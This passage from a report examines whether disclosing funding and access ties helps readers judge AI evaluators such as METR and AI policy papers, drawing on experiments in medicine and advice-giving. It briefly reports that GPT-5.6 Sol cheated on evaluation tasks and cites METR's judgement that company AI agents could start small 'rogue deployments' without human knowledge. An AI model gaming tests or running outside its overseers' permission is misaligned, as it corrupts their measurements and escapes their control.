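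Confidentiality also limits what an evaluator can disclose about itself. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that METR's confidentiality rules cover funding and relationships with AI companies. For unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved know the developer's name. Readers of METR's comments on AI policy may therefore not know which company it is testing a model for.

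### How evaluators compare with the paid advisors

Applying the experiments to evaluators is an inference, and one reason for caution is that the incentives differ. A conflicted advisor in the coin-jar experiment profited directly from overestimates. An evaluator who wants another contract has to please the developer, who presumably cares what the public believes, but this is a less direct reason to exaggerate.

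Evaluators have at least as much room for judgment as those advisors. One of METR's main measures is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model can complete it half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the result depended on how METR treated the cheating. Counting those attempts as failures gave about 11 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR published all three figures and said none of them was robust. A less careful evaluator could have published only the most convenient figure and defended it as an honest choice. Even a mathematics benchmark leaves some room for judgment, since scores can change with the amount of computing allowed, the software around the model and the problems selected. This room for judgment makes disclosure more likely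 to backfire, because recipients can't easily tell a biased choice from a reasonable one.

It is also unclear which of those figures OpenAI would have preferred, since a long time horizon helps to sell a model but also suggests that the model needs stronger safeguards. METR's donors might prefer a long one, because they are paying for early warnings about dangerous AI. Coin-jar recipients who read the disclosure knew that their advisor wanted a high number, but someone who learns only that METR uses free OpenAI models doesn't know whether to adjust METR's figures up or down.

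Feedback is better for claims about ability than for claims about risk. If an evaluator overstates how well a model writes software, the model's users will probably notice soon after release. It is much harder to check METR's conclusion that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make them highly robust. If no such deployment comes to light, the risk may have been low, or the companies may have been lucky. Backfire therefore seems more likely for judgments about risk, though feedback on mathematics can also be slow, since the FrontierMath corrections took 19 months.

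Other researchers can repeat an evaluator's test if the model and the tasks are public. But Epoch AI has published only 12 FrontierMath problems, and it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the ones OpenAI commissioned. Outsiders can't repeat an assessment of a company's internal systems. Using several evaluators, as Anthropic is doing with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, could help, since recipients in the house-price research discounted biased advice better when they also saw unbiased advice. However, a second evaluator helps much less if both depend on the same company for access.

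Professional norms probably make backfire less likely. Sah found that disclosure tended to reduce bias when the advisor's role called for putting the other person first, and METR describes accurate and impartial assessments as its highest priority. METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol also fits her account, because it combined the disclosure with a warning not to rely on the evaluation too much. But nobody knows how METR would have written the report without the disclosure. Evaluation is also a young field, and evaluators have no equivalent of a medical licence that can be revoked.

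The last difference is whether evaluators can refuse the conflict, which is the condition with the strongest evidence that disclosure helps. They can refuse money, as METR does, and a public list of funders gives them a reason to. Access is harder to refuse, because without it they can't study unreleased models or internal safeguards. In this respect they are more like the coin-jar advisors, who had no choice. Of the 15 model evaluation reports METR lists from March 2023 to September 2026, it produced 12 in partnership with developers. The other three had no company involvement, and all covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download.

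## How readers treat disclosed funding in AI research and policy papers

Someone who reads an AI paper or policy report usually has no contact with its author and sees only a line about who paid for it. The closest evidence on what readers do with such a line comes from a randomised trial at a medical journal, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, described in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019). The journal already asked authors about their conflicts of interest but did not normally show their answers to peer reviewers, the outside experts who advise on whether to publish a manuscript.

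The trial ran from June 2014 to January 2018 and involved 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. Authors reported a conflict of interest in 35% of the manuscripts. Software emailed the authors' exact answers about conflicts to about half of the reviewers. The reviewers didn't know who the authors were, and the editors didn't know that a trial was under way.

The disclosures made no detectable difference. Reviewers who received them rated manuscripts 2.74 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.70 for those who did not. When authors had reported a conflict, reviewers who knew about it gave slightly higher ratings (2.96 against 2.85), though the difference could easily be chance (95% interval −0.05 to 0.26). The journal's editors had typically said they would need a difference of 0.4 to change their decision on a manuscript, so the trial rules out an average reduction in ratings large enough to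 change those decisions.

Yet the reviewers strongly believed that they could correct for a conflict once they knew about it. Of those who received a disclosure, 78% remembered it. When the researchers asked the reviewers what rating they would have given in the other group, their answers hardly differed from their real ratings.

John and colleagues point out that nobody tells reviewers what to do with a disclosure. Reviewers could recommend rejection, check the methods more closely or ask for another expert, and there is no consensus on which is right. Many of the conflicts may also have looked harmless. The form asked about any grant, so a manuscript with government funding counted as conflicted, and only 115 manuscripts reported money from a company. Reviewers of the conflicted manuscripts averaged 2.11 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) when asked whether the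 authors had significant conflicts. How much lower the ratings should have been depends on how biased the manuscripts were, which nobody knows.

The 2025 paper template for NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to declare the funding for their work and any related financial interests, but told them to leave that section out of the anonymous version that reviewers read. If AI reviewers resemble medical reviewers, showing them this section would change little.

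### Distrusting sound work

Readers can also distrust research that deserves to be believed. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes a 2012 experiment by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, who showed 269 American physicians summaries of invented trials of invented drugs. Each physician read three, which varied in the trial's rigour and in whether they listed a large drug company, the US National Institutes of Health or no one as the funder. The physicians could tell strong trials from weak ones, but at the same level of rigour, they found company-funded trials less credible and were less willing to act on them.

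This worried the researchers because it applied even to large, well-designed trials. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012), they thought a trial's rigour should matter more to its credibility than who funded it. The Incidental Economist replies that some extra distrust may be rational, because companies have withheld data, left negative results unpublished and hired ghostwriters, and readers can't detect any of this from a description of the methods. It is still unclear how much readers should discount company-funded trials, since a list of scandals doesn't show how common these practices are or whether other funders are better.

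Other experiments found that disclosing funding caused little or no distrust. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists judged a fictitious drug trial about equally reliable whether or not they saw that a company had funded it. Psychiatrists who received industry funding or visits from drug company representatives found the trial more credible. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* reports no evidence that these disclosures had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions.

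The difference may come from the design of Kesselheim's experiment. John and colleagues note that people who read several summaries with different disclosures in quick succession will notice the funding more than a real reviewer with a single paper. These participants may also give the answer they think doctors are supposed to give. In *Failure to discount for conflict of interest when evaluating medical literature*, physicians believed they should discount conflicted research, but did so only when they could compare two studies directly. Someone reading a single AI paper can't make that comparison.

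Disclosing a conflict of interest can also damage trust in an advisor whose advice is plainly good. Sah and Feiler call this the disclosure penalty in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*. In their first experiment, 374 participants chose between two lotteries, one worth $17 on average and the other $13. A "financial advisor" always recommended the better one. Half the participants also learned that the advisor would get a $10 bonus if they chose the recommended lottery.

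After the disclosure, 33% of participants wanted a different advisor for the next round, compared with 14% without it. The increase appeared even among participants who could see every prize and check the advice for themselves. Some also acted against their own interest. After a disclosure, 85% chose the better lottery, compared with 93% without one (p = .04). Sah and Feiler think people ask themselves what kind of person accepts such a conflict. Participants penalized the advisor less when they learned that the advisor had no control over the conflict.

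They also found an opposite effect, the altruistic signal. Disclosure raises trust when it reveals that the advisor recommended something that cost him money. The net effect depends on which of the two is stronger.

If these results carry over to AI, a paper with sound methods could lose readers because it discloses funding from an AI company or from a philanthropy concerned about AI risk. Disclosure might help a company-funded paper that reports dangerous behaviour in the company's own model. But readers would need to know that the finding harms the funder's interests, and a report that a model is dangerously capable may also advertise the model.

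### When disclosure raises trust

Readers sometimes trust an author more after a disclosure because they take it as a sign of expertise. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found this with sponsored blog posts, in contrast to much earlier research on disclosure.

*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes experiments in which participants aged 18 to 24 read a real blog post about making a small room look bigger. The blogger, Carly, praised an apartment-finding website in the post. Some participants also saw a statement, in larger bold type, that the website had paid her to review it. These participants were more inclined to share the post, visit the website and take Carly's advice, and they rated her expertise higher. Fewer than half could recall the disclosure, so most were probably not reasoning about it.

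When the researchers asked participants to write down their thoughts about the disclosure, the post became less persuasive, but it often remained at least as persuasive as the version with no disclosure. Making readers think about the conflict mostly cancelled the unintended benefit the blogger got from disclosing it, but didn't reliably make them discount the post.

Sah found the same pattern with a more serious decision. About 450 men watched an actor playing a surgeon explain two treatments for prostate cancer, surgery and radiation. Men who heard him add that he was biased towards surgery because he was a surgeon trusted his expertise more, and 74% of them chose surgery, compared with 65% of those who didn't hear this.

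A line naming an AI company as funder could plausibly work the same way. Readers may infer that a company with its own experts thought the authors worth paying, and perhaps that the authors saw things outsiders can't. A grant from a well-known philanthropy also suggests that somebody checked the authors' credentials. This is an inference from blogs and medicine, though, and a policy analyst may be looking for who funded a paper, while a student looking for decorating tips has little reason to dwell on who paid the blogger. The effect seems most likely among people who skim a report for its conclusions, who probably outnumber those who study it.

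Readers who take disclosed company funding as a sign of expertise are partly right, because authors with access to a company's systems often know more. But it is a mistake to treat the funding as evidence of knowledge without also asking what the funder hoped to get in return.

### Disclosure in person

Disclosure can also pressure people to follow advice they distrust. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain showed this in *The Burden of Disclosure* with 120 pairs of strangers in Pittsburgh. In each pair, an advisor advised a chooser on which of two dice to roll for prizes. Die A had much better prizes, and choosers could see all the prizes. Most advisors had a conflict of interest, because they got their own roll only if the chooser picked die B.

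Among choosers whose conflicted advisor recommended die B, 21 of 40 (53%) took it when the conflict was hidden, and 29 of 36 (81%) took it when the advisor disclosed the conflict in writing. Choosers who saw the disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but felt more uncomfortable about refusing. When the prizes were worth more than twice as much, 36% took die B without disclosure and 82% took it with disclosure.

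The researchers attribute the pressure partly to a "panhandler effect", in which the disclosure works like a request for a favour. Sah adds a second cause, insinuation anxiety, the fear that rejecting the advice will look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty.

Both depend on the advisor knowing that the recipient knows. In a further experiment, every chooser learned about the conflict, some from the advisor and others from a private note in their instructions. Of those who heard it from the advisor, 84% followed the bad advice, compared with 52% of those who read it in the note. Trust was about the same in both groups. In another experiment, 88% followed the advice with the advisor present, but 50% kept to it once the advisor had left and they could change their minds.

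This pressure matters more when an expert briefs an official in person than when the official reads a published report, because a reader can reject a report without facing its author. An official who has just heard that an expert's institute takes money from an AI company, or from a philanthropy campaigning for regulation, may find it awkward to call the recommendation biased. The pressure is probably weaker than in the dice experiment, though, because the choosers there decided on the spot whether their advisor won a prize, while an institute usually keeps its funding whatever the official decides.

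Disclosure from a third party before the meeting should remove most of the pressure, but people may still not discount the advice. Sah and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic tested this with about 1,900 patients. Some received a letter before their appointment if their physician had at least $20,000 in financial ties to industry. Afterwards, 57% of them knew about the ties, but they trusted their physicians no less and kept their appointments just as often.

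### What a funder's name leaves out

A reader can correct for bias only by knowing its direction and approximate size, and a funder's name reveals neither. Suppose a large AI developer supports a proposed testing rule because smaller competitors couldn't afford to comply. It funds a policy report, which discloses the funding and estimates the rule's cost at $100 million a year, when the true cost is $120 million. A reader assumes that the developer opposes the rule, guesses that the report overstates the cost by a quarter, and corrects the figure to $80 million. The correction doubles the error from $20 million to $40 million.

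Now suppose the funder is a philanthropy that worries about AI risk. The reader assumes it wants the rule to look cheap, and so raises the report's cost estimate. But the philanthropy may have chosen an author who already thought the rule was cheap and would have published the same figure without the grant. Companies can choose authors this way too. The money then affects which reports exist more than what any of them contains, and readers can't correct for that by adjusting the figure in one report.

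The evaluators in the previous section cover both kinds of funding, since OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and METR relies on donors. In both cases, readers need to know more than who the funder is. Learning that OpenAI had most of the FrontierMath solutions was much more useful than learning that it had paid for the benchmark, because readers then knew which result to doubt and why.

Medical researchers have moved towards this kind of detail. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting clinical trials, asks authors to disclose their conflicts and describe any steps they took to keep those conflicts from influencing the trial's design, conduct, analysis or reporting. Readers still have to judge whether the steps were enough, but they know where to look for bias.

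### How disclosures get lost

Many people learn about a result from a news story, a social media post or somebody else's report, which can easily leave out the funding disclosure. For example, the revised FrontierMath paper disclosed OpenAI's support in its acknowledgements. People who saw o3's score on the benchmark elsewhere had to open that paper to learn about the support, unless whoever repeated the score also mentioned it.

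Even universities omit details when they publicise their own research. Carnegie Mellon's press release on the peer-review trial (Maderer, 2019, in *Study*) leaves out who paid for the trial. It also gives the number of reviewers as more than 3,300 instead of 838, apparently because it counts each agreement to review a manuscript as a different person. The Incidental Economist was more careful with Kesselheim's study and noted, "for irony's sake only", that three of its nine authors had received money from drug companies or their trade association.

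Putting disclosures in a public database doesn't solve the problem, because people still have to find them. US law requires drug and device companies to report their payments to physicians, but Sah cites a study in which only 8% of participants managed to find their own doctor's entry on a website that publishes those payments.

Financial regulators tried to ensure that people who saw an analyst's advice also saw the disclosure. Cain describes rules, introduced after the Enron scandal, that barred stock analysts from talking to newspapers that failed to disclose the analysts' conflicts. An AI researcher could ask a reporter to disclose the researcher's funding, but the request wouldn't bind other outlets that later rewrote the story.

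### Biased and unbiased advice side by side

Seeing unbiased advice as well helped recipients in the 2011 house-price article to discount biased advice. Those with only one conflicted advisor took the advice almost at face value, whether or not the advisor disclosed the conflict. But Loewenstein and colleagues report that the comparison helped only under nearly perfect conditions:

- recipients knew that the unbiased advice was unbiased;
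- they knew that the other advice came from someone with a conflict;
- the conflicted advice was clearly biased;
- they received both pieces of advice at the same time.

AI reports will rarely meet all four conditions. Many experts on advanced AI depend on companies for money or access, or on philanthropies with strong views about its risks, so it is hard to find an author everyone would accept as unbiased. Bias is also hard to see when honest estimates differ widely, as METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol did. The last condition is the easiest to arrange, because an official can ask for two reports by the same date and read them together.

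The second report has to be good, however. In four experiments reported in *Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions*, Sah and Loewenstein found that advisors gave more biased advice when they knew a second opinion was available. The bias grew when they knew the second opinion was poor and shrank when they knew it was good.
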